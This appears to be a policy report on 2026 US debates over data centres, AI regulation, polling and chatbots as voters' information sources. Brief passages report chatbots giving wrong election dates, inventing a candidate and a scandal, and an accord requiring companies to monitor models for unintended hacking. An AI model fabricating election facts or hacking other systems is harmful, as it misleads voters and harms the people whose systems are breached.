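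The industry's side won again on 1 December in Clarksville, Arkansas. About 65% of roughly 1,000 voters approved bonds and tax breaks for a $6.6 billion data centre, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Opponents had collected 425 signatures to force the vote, but only about 350 people voted against the bonds. One organiser thought the developer's spending, including a $150,000 donation to local schools, had won people over. A state legislator who backed the project said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, officials and the company.

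Construction had begun in both towns, which may have made further opposition seem pointless. But construction had also begun in Ashville, Ohio, where 82% of voters rejected the village's agreement with the developer. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists two more votes due in December, one in Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day pause and one in Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

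Voters also removed officials, recalling three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor in Urbana. In Cave City, a council member who had voted for a pause on data centres defeated the two-term mayor who had opposed it, according to WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026). A mistaken belief about water can decide who becomes mayor in a small town with one huge proposal.

### What people believed about data centres

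Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) gives the best picture of what people believed before the votes. Pew surveyed 8,512 American adults in January. The table leaves out the quarter of respondents who had heard nothing about data centres.

| Effect of data centres on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 14% | 17% |
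| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 17% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 12% | 27% |

People who had heard more about data centres were more negative about them. Of those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centres were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The deficit model would predict the opposite, unless much of what people had heard was false.

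Pew asked about the environment without singling out water, but in the University of Virginia survey, opponents in both parties mentioned "water" and "power" far more often than anything else. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs, community and the future. Most of the argument is therefore about water, electricity, jobs and the taxes that pay for local services, and there is some evidence on each.

### Water

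Data centres use very little of America's water. In 2023 they used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day, about 0.2% of the roughly 132 billion the whole country consumed, according to figures from Masley that Willison (2025) quotes. Masley campaigns against what he sees as a panic about water and says he isn't an expert, but the experts who spoke to WIRED broadly agreed with him about the country as a whole. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, said water wasn't a nationwide crisis in the near term but would be "a big problem" in places already short of it.

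A data centre can use a tiny share of the country's water and still use far more than all the homes in a small town. Suppose the 5,000 people in our Ohio town each use 80 gallons a day at home, or 400,000 gallons in total. Google says the data centre where it uses the most water, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024. That is about 0.002% of what the country consumes, but nearly seven times what the town's homes use. Most data centres use far less. Virginia's legislative audit commission, which studied the world's largest cluster of data centres, reported in 2024 that most used no more water than a large office building, though a few used much more.

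Voters may not be able to find out which kind of data centre is coming to their town, because many companies use confidentiality agreements to hide basic facts about their projects. In 2022, a city in Oregon fought a newspaper in court for months to avoid revealing how much water a Google data centre used, calling the figure a trade secret.

The error in Karen Hao's book also depended on a comparison, this time between the water use of Google's planned data centre near Santiago and that of the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, the district where Google wanted to build. The data centre figure was right, because Google had told the Chilean government that it could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. The mistake was in the residents' figure, which implied that each person used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water. A reader could have caught this with a calculator, and Hao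 accepts that checking whether the number made sense would have exposed the error.

In the corrected comparison, the data centre's maximum water use is slightly more than the residents used, but it is about 10% of what the whole water system sold in 2019. That system supplies about 650,000 people, including those in neighbouring districts. Masley expects the data centre would have used far less than its maximum, as a Google site in Oregon does, and estimates its share at 3%. He makes a small error in converting daily use to yearly use, but the result still rounds to 3%.

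None of this makes the residents' worries foolish. In 2019, years before the book came out, the local group that fought the project found the figure of 169 litres a second in Google's own filing. Chile was already nine years into a severe drought. A court later ordered Google to reconsider how climate change would affect the local aquifer, and Google dropped the plan in 2024. Someone in Ohio who opposed data centres only because of the thousandfold figure should have changed her mind when Hao corrected it, but a resident of Cerrillos who thought no company should take that much water during a drought had no reason to.

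Hao also corrected her claim that AI worldwide could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. In the study she relied on, that is the amount AI would withdraw, mostly at power stations, which take water from a river and return most of it. Only about 9% would evaporate. Many voters probably don't know the difference between withdrawing and consuming water, which can change an estimate tenfold.

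Limits on water use can also increase demand for electricity, because data centres that cool their computers by evaporating water need less electricity for cooling than those that save water. A developer could comply with the Kansas limit of 100,000 gallons a day by using more electric cooling. This would protect the wells but add to the demand for power, which is voters' other main worry.

### Electricity bills

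A data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. Suppose a utility sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year and has costs of $100 million, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another half a billion. If serving it costs an extra $30 million, the price can fall to 8.7 cents for everyone, because the data centre shares the cost of the existing wires and power stations. If the utility instead has to spend an extra $80 million on new ones, the price rises to 12 cents.

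Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported in 2025 that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the American states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. But spare capacity has since become scarce in some regions. Ohio belongs to PJM, a grid covering all or part of 13 states, which pays power stations in advance to be available. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year starting in June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

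The 38% of Americans who thought data centres were bad for home energy costs were therefore largely right about Ohio, but may be wrong about some other places. In Missouri, the manager of an electric cooperative told county commissioners that bills would rise less with a proposed data centre than without it, according to KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026). He may be right, but his cooperative would sell the data centre its power, so it had a financial interest in the project.

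The belief that a local ban will keep local bills down is more doubtful. A town that bans a data centre keeps its water, which usually comes from a nearby river or aquifer, but PJM's payments depend mostly on demand across the region. If Sunbury, Ohio, keeps out a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county, Sunbury's households will face much the same increase in their bills and get none of the tax revenue. A state law that made data centres pay the full cost of their power would deal with the problem more directly. An Arkansas senator introduced such a bill the day after the Clarksville vote.

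### Jobs and tax revenue

A legislator who supports Clarksville's data centre says it will bring more than 200 permanent jobs, which would be only one job for every $33 million of investment. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical data centre building employed about 50 people full time, compared with as many as 1,500 at the height of construction. The people who told Pew that data centres are good for local jobs are right while construction lasts, but any who expect thousands of permanent jobs are making a mistake that favours the industry.

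Taxes are harder to judge because different governments gain and lose. Forty states subsidise data centres, mostly by exempting their equipment from sales tax, and ten of those states each lose more than $100 million a year, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants to end the subsidies. Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion. But in Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provided almost a third of the local government's revenue. So a Loudoun voter who says data centres pay for the schools and a voter elsewhere in Virginia who says they cost her money can both be right.

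Forecasts for a single project are even less reliable. In the Missouri case, the developer, Crusoe, said its agreement would bring in almost $100 million over 25 years. The county itself estimated that fire services alone would receive up to $227 million, and schools nearly $500 million. The two estimates may cover different taxes, but a resident who heard both would have struggled to tell how much the county would get. Perry's measure is a sensible response. It makes developers post a bond to back up their promises before they receive incentives, so voters don't have to know whether a forecast is right, because the developer has to pay if it is wrong.

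### Whether opposition would survive correction

Messages about AI and the environment can change what people believe. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read a short text about AI's environmental benefits, a short text about its harms, or nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive text raised the average by about 21 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29. Whether the text quoted a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

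Policy views changed much less. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, on a similar scale, rose by about 5 points after the negative text and fell by about 4 after the positive one, though the fall could have been due to chance. A 50-point gap in beliefs came with a gap of only about 10 points in support for regulation. The experiment didn't measure views on building a data centre nearby, and each text presented one side of the issue instead of correcting an error. It also measured people's views immediately after they read the text, before they could forget it or hear a reply.

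The Rainey Center claims that opposition "collapses when voters hear the truth", based on its question about recycled water. Its published summary names no funder and describes no comparison group. Clark and Halsey used a comparison group and found that opinion hardly changed. The Rainey Center's summary also says that 55% of voters held "negative or uncertain" beliefs about data centres' water use, which counts people who said they didn't know as misinformed. Supporters of GM crops likewise counted Europeans as misinformed when they didn't know whether tomatoes have genes.

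Even a very successful campaign to correct mistaken beliefs about water would probably have left most of the results the same. In Sunbury, 79% voted for the ban, which would have failed only if about 37% of its supporters had switched sides. If one supporter in ten had switched in every Ohio vote, the industry's side would have won two of the 21 measures, in Grove City and Sprigg Township. If one in five had switched, it would have won four.

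Correcting every mistake would also lose the industry some votes. A person who supports a data centre because she expects thousands of permanent jobs might oppose it after learning that there will be 50. Campaigns to educate voters rarely mention how few permanent jobs there will be.

Many opponents also have reasons that don't depend on factual mistakes. Kristin Wade works in technology and thinks America needs data centres, but she helped to collect more than 11,000 signatures for a vote in Coweta County, Georgia, on 12 January 2027. She objects to how the county rezoned rural land for a data centre, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*. She would prefer to put data centres on industrial land, but will vote for a complete ban if that is the only choice. Opponents can also resent secrecy. In Harwood, the mayor had signed a confidentiality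 agreement with the developer two months before construction started.

Others may think AI isn't worth the water. A single hamburger takes more than 400 gallons to produce, according to WIRED, and few people campaign against hamburgers. Someone who likes hamburgers and doesn't want AI can consistently object only to AI's water use, because they care about what the water is used for as well as how much is used.

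Compensation might change more votes than facts would. The median non-supporter in the Virginia survey asked for $10,000. Paying that to each of Clarksville's roughly 9,400 residents would cost about $94 million, or 1.4% of the project's price. If half of all non-supporters accepted, support in a typical community would rise from about 17% to about 59%. People may not do what they tell a pollster they would, and wealthier people asked for more, but the sums are small compared with what these companies are spending.

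### Deciding where data centres go

The November votes mostly affected projects that developers had proposed but not started. In Trenton, Ohio, campaigners hope the new limit will keep out an 18-building Amazon data centre, but it probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus already under construction nearby (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). None of Ohio's measures covered the state's largest project. OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts, 320 times the 25-megawatt limit, at a planned campus in Pike County, with the first capacity due in 2028 (UA.News, *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*).

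There is little good evidence on how much construction local opposition has stopped. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. It gives no source for these figures. If they are right, the delayed capacity was equal to about 6% of what companies expected to open. If capacity were doubling every year, losing 6% of it would set the industry back about a month.

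Other counts are much higher. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone. That total includes projects that opponents fought without a ban, and the delayed projects may still open. Neither figure includes the bans of November 2026, which were too recent. Their main effect will be on what companies propose next, which is hard to measure because nobody records the projects that developers decide against proposing.

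Developers can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia as a sign of this, but gives no evidence that American votes caused the expansion. The National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will become more valuable because new limits protect them from competition. If so, companies that already own data centres will be among those that gain most from the votes.

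A limit on data centres across many states would probably slow AI progress and give legislators more time, because training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of computers. Campaigners in Ohio failed to get a statewide 25-megawatt limit onto the 2026 ballot but are collecting signatures again. A voter who wants AI to develop more slowly can reasonably support such a limit even if she is wrong about the water.

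A power limit would be a crude way to govern AI, because it treats a data centre that stores hospital records the same as one that trains a model capable of cyberattacks. It might not even prevent that training if the company spread the work over smaller sites, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts. None of Ohio's 21 measures dealt with what companies do with their computers, such as whether they test a model before releasing it or how they stop it from breaking into other companies' systems.

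The industry responded to the issues the measures did cover. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its data centres' electricity and infrastructure and to introduce new plans to protect the environment, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). If it keeps these promises, people who voted because of their power bills will have gained something. A Trenton resident who voted for the limit because she thought AI would take her job will still have to compete with the same models, which may run on the nearby Amazon campus.

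## Public opinion and American AI law, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, rules on how companies test and release AI models have come from legislatures and the White House, not from ballot measures. Voters' beliefs can therefore affect these rules only if politicians respond to them. Political scientists use the term *responsiveness* for how much policy changes when public opinion does. Since 2024, most polls have found that majorities favour stricter AI rules. In that time, politicians vetoed California's most ambitious bill, passed several milder ones and signed a voluntary agreement with the industry.

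### California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, check whether a model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused such harm.

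The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found between 59% and 70% in favour of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, AIPI mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes but no costs. The Chamber warned respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, though few small startups could afford to train a model the bill covered.

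Most respondents had probably never heard of SB 1047, so each poll largely measured reactions to the pollster's description of it. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, there were polls to support either decision. He objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were being used for something risky, and that a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous month, so he wasn't against AI laws in general.

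### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't follow fifty different sets of rules. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July, after a compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

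This matched public opinion. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against the ban, found that voters opposed it by about three to one. Many people seem to want state laws mainly as a stopgap. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law, 20% would simply let states set their own rules, and 16% wouldn't let states regulate AI at all.

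But senators also had other reasons to remove the ban. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to drop it, since it would have taken power from their states. The margin exaggerates how strongly senators felt, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. The vote is good evidence that the Senate would reject an unpopular measure that governors also disliked, but it is no evidence that the Senate would pass a measure because the public supported it.

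The Trump administration then pursued much the same aim without a vote in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

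### What the states passed

Exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outsiders to test a model, or companies to be able to shut one down.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, sponsored by state assembly member Alex Bores. It would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois enacted a narrower law in August 2025 that barred companies from offering AI therapy in place of a licensed professional.

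In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on giving people notice. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Voters wanted more regulation, and in three of these states they got some, but a shift in public opinion can't easily explain why Newsom changed his mind, because AIPI had already found most Californians in favour in 2024. By 2025 the bill had changed. It required much less of AI companies, and one of them, Anthropic, endorsed it.

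### A voluntary accord

Federal policy is further from what the polls show. The Next Web reports that the White House drafted an executive order requiring 90 days of testing, scrapped it in May 2026, and replaced it in June with one that asks companies to submit their models for review 30 days before release.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its own models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor each check whether the monitoring works, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, and companies are not legally required to follow it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry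 accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

In its June poll AIPI had asked voters to choose between pairs of options.

| First option | Second option | Prefer first | Prefer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government review of advanced models | Required review | 22% | 65% |
| Safety standards led by companies | Standards led by government | 24% | 62% |
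| No regulation of AI developers | Mandatory guardrails | 8% | 78% |
| No regulation of AI developers | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 17% | 63% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

Republicans preferred required review to voluntary review by 62% to 24%, so most of the president's own party wanted more than the accord. AIPI has an interest in such results, but it also gave respondents arguments on both sides. After reading that a formal safety review might create red tape and slow innovation, 65% still supported one and 19% opposed it.

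The last two rows of the table show that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. If the only alternative is no regulation, 63% of respondents would ban more powerful AI for now, but only 21% would if guardrails are available. Polls like this need to be used carefully, because a senator who wants a ban can quote the first figure and her opponent can quote the second. The public clearly wants companies to face more requirements, but it hasn't chosen a particular law.

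Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries and concluded that America's approach fits public preferences less well than the EU's or China's, even among Americans. They described that approach as putting innovation first and leaving much to the market. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the approach didn't conflict with their views on that point.

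### Why wide support moves few votes

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". An October New York Times/Siena poll, cited by the Cato Institute, found that less than 1% of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup found that voters ranked the subject tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

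In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers named the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staffers, 93% named the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centres.

Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 1% of them choose a candidate mainly because of AI. If 2,000 of those 3,000 want stricter rules and 1,000 want looser ones, a representative who opposes a testing law loses a net 1,000 votes. She can ignore that loss unless the race is very close, even if two thirds of her district disagrees with her.

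Polls that ask voters only about their most important issue probably understate how much AI matters to them. Someone who blames data centres for her power bill may well answer "the cost of living". An issue that ranks third for a voter can also affect her choice if the candidates agree on the first two.

### What the exit polls measured

The November exit polls seem to show something very different. When asked about "AI and data centers", 23% of voters called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites the combined 56% as evidence that concerns about AI played "a seminal role" in the elections.

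The 56% and the 1% are compatible because voters could call as many issues major as they liked. Roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said so of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When people in the CBS poll had to pick one issue from a list, they most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. The Cato Institute notes that AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls.

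The question also combines two subjects. A farmer who doesn't want a data centre next door, a programmer who fears for her job and an electrician who hopes to wire the new building could all answer "major factor", so we can't tell how many of the 56% cared about AI itself, or what any of them wanted the government to do. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that more than half of voters called "AI data centers" a major factor. That may not be independent confirmation, because television networks often share exit poll data.

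A comparison of states offers weak evidence that local campaigns did not produce these answers. The combined figure was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio held 21 of November's 41 local data centre measures and the other two states held none, so local campaigns should have made Ohio's figure clearly higher. Voters may have been thinking of AI in general or of data centres they had read about, or people may call most issues major when a questionnaire lists them.

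### Campaign money

*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports candidates friendly to the industry. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, supports candidates who want stricter rules. In Democratic primaries, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, and Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on Jared Moskowitz in Florida.

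Leading the Future's best-known target was Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a crowded Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Its advertisements attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Many of both networks' advertisements didn't mention AI. Leading the Future, the industry's network, had reason to avoid the subject because most voters disagreed with its position. But Public First had public opinion on its side and often avoided AI too, which suggests that both networks thought other issues would win more votes.

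Bores's defeat is therefore poor evidence that primary voters disliked his law. Other legislators may still have concluded that anyone who writes an AI law will face well-funded opponents. Campaign money can thus weaken the link between public opinion and policy without changing what voters believe about AI.

Industry money achieved little in the general election. A committee linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and won. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, and the CBS News exit polls suggest this was mostly because of the economy and Trump. Finding out whether AI helped would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on it with similar Democrats who didn't. Elon Musk's $224 million for Texas Republicans,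 which news reports often count as technology money, is even harder to interpret, because he has many reasons to support Republicans.

### Whose opinions become policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to national policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and people with high incomes, counted the major interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Once they adjusted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect.

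They also found that most proposals fail. Even changes that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time, so it isn't surprising that Congress has not passed a testing requirement with 65% support.

J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that most middle-income people and most rich people wanted the same thing on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time. Gilens and Page can answer that ordinary people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

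The rich don't seem to have overruled everyone else on AI policy. People with higher incomes like AI more. In Balara (2026), *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 54% of voters in households earning at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulating AI rose with income. Well-paid, well-educated professionals put less weight on safety than others, but more strongly preferred government authority to company authority. If their opinions had decided federal policy, it probably wouldn't have been voluntary for companies.

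Interest groups explain the result better. The companies kept control of their own testing under the accord, and the less demanding bills became law in California and New York. But the industry isn't a single interest group. Many of its leaders said this autumn that governments should help supervise AI, though it isn't clear how much supervision they would accept.

The low salience of AI could also explain the gap between public opinion and AI law. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips reported in 2012 that, across 39 policies, American states did what the majority wanted only about half the time, and more often when an issue was prominent. On AI, politicians have responded most to the subjects that voters campaign about, such as power bills.

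### Whether voters follow their party

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz also questioned whether policy that matches what voters want shows responsiveness, since voters may have taken their opinions from the politicians who made the policy.

Lenz used surveys of the same people taken before and after an issue became prominent. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Lenz found that people who learned where the candidates stood tended to adopt the position of the one they already supported. There was little sign that people who already liked the proposal moved towards Bush, as they should have if voters chose candidates by their policies.

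AI could also become a partisan issue. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects were already associated with political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining. But the researchers interviewed people only once, so they can't tell whether party supporters copied their leaders or chose leaders who shared their views.

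So far, Republicans haven't adopted Trump's position on AI regulation. About a week after he signed the order on voluntary review, an AIPI poll found that most Republicans wanted review to be mandatory. Few of them had probably noticed the order, though, since he signed it in private. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

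Voters had few clear cues on AI. In a March NBC poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% chose Democrats, and 33% thought neither party was adequate. Candidates from both parties campaigned on AI's effects on jobs, power bills and children, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

Republican voters in November neither adopted their leaders' position on data centres nor left the party over it. Most told CBS they didn't want a new data centre in their area, but they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Low salience explains this better than Lenz's theory does, because voters who don't choose a party by its position on AI have no need to reconcile their views on AI with their choice of party. That could change if AI becomes an issue that regularly divides the parties.

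Public opinion has helped to stop an unpopular proposal but has rarely got a popular one passed. This limits the harm that mistaken beliefs can do. Voters who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database have had almost no influence on what SB 53 requires, but the same is true of voters who understand AI perfectly.

### Congress and the White House since November

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They still can't end a filibuster or override a veto alone, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) notes. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators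 and about 31 Republican representatives.

The White House argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the most in wealth and security, so America must not fall behind. It wants one light national standard instead of fifty state standards, and trusts companies to work with outside auditors on safety. It has also asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs down. Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth* reports that three days after the election Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". The Justice Department has set up a task force to pursue people who use advanced AI for crime.

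Most Democrats argue that companies can't reliably regulate themselves when their products could do so much harm. They want independent safety assessments, clear rules on who pays for damage, and protection from higher power bills. Some on their side would go much further. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

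Some Republicans also want stricter rules. Senator Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have written a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep their power over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

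That limit comes from a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the draft in June. The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and reports of safety incidents, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill is much closer than the accord to what AIPI's respondents wanted.

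Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill to let states keep stronger laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. With the new majority, she may be able to pass it in the House without him, but losing Republican support would make it harder to get the bill through the Senate and past Trump.

Legislators have found it easier to compromise on household electricity costs. On 9 November, before the newly elected members took their seats, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change how the federal government issues permits and protect households from the cost of supplying power to data centres.

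By early December legislators still hadn't agreed on which safety rules to pass or whether federal law should override state law. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a group to write AI bills and respond to incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, said in October that he might create a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' powers.

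## Chatbots as a source of voters' beliefs

Austrians who voted on nuclear power in 1978 learned about it from newspapers, politicians and one another. Americans voting on AI can also ask ChatGPT, which is made by one of the companies that new laws would regulate. Chatbots might correct some of voters' mistaken beliefs, or they might give millions of people the same wrong answer.

### How many voters ask

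Only a minority of American voters deliberately use chatbots for politics. In a Rainey Center poll from May 2026, described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, 9% said they had ever used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a poll of 1,892 registered voters from the same month, in which 15% said they were likely to ask a chatbot about candidates. The figure was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65. These answers describe plans, so they don't show how many voters actually asked.

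Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. In the same poll, 62% expected to look candidates up on Google, which often puts an AI-written summary above the links. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* describes a survey of 2,005 UK adults around the local and devolved elections of May 2026. This survey counted AI search as well as chatbots and found wider use. One in five said they had used a chatbot or AI search to find information about those elections, according to Anchor Change.

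### How often the answers were wrong

On 27 March 2026, before Scotland's parliamentary election, the think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika. It asked each one 75 questions about three real constituencies, according to Chambers in *A Scottish Post*. About 34% of the answers contained factual errors. The news site Local Government Lawyer lists some of them, including the wrong election date, wrong advice about bringing identification, a candidate who didn't exist and an invented expenses scandal. The 34% figure doesn't distinguish errors that could stop someone from voting, such as a wrong date, from those that could change their vote, such as an invented scandal.

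Error rates differed greatly between services. A blog post, *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation*, gives 46.2% for ChatGPT and 9% for Grok. It puts the average at 44.4%, counting answers that were at least partly wrong, which may be a broader definition than the one behind the 34%. Neither average measures how often British voters were misled, because Demos ran the test on a single day, its questions were about local details that are probably hard for chatbots, and few people would ask Replika about an election.

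An American test produced a similar result. Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of their answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The headline in Anchor Change, a newsletter written by one of Forum AI's experts, is that AI tools are "wrong 90% of the time", but that figure also includes answers that the experts considered biased or badly sourced.

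Chatbots also look less reliable when a study counts answers that contain any error than when it counts individual claims that are wrong. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers will contain at least one error, even though 96% of the claims are right.

Chatbots' effect on democracy depends on whether they are worse than the sources voters would otherwise use. In an experiment published by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in 2026, people learned as much about politics from talking to a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. But people may check a chatbot's answers less. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of those who used AI for political information trusted what it gave them, and trust was much lower among everyone else. The difference may only mean that people who trust AI are more likely to use it.

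### Changing minds with facts

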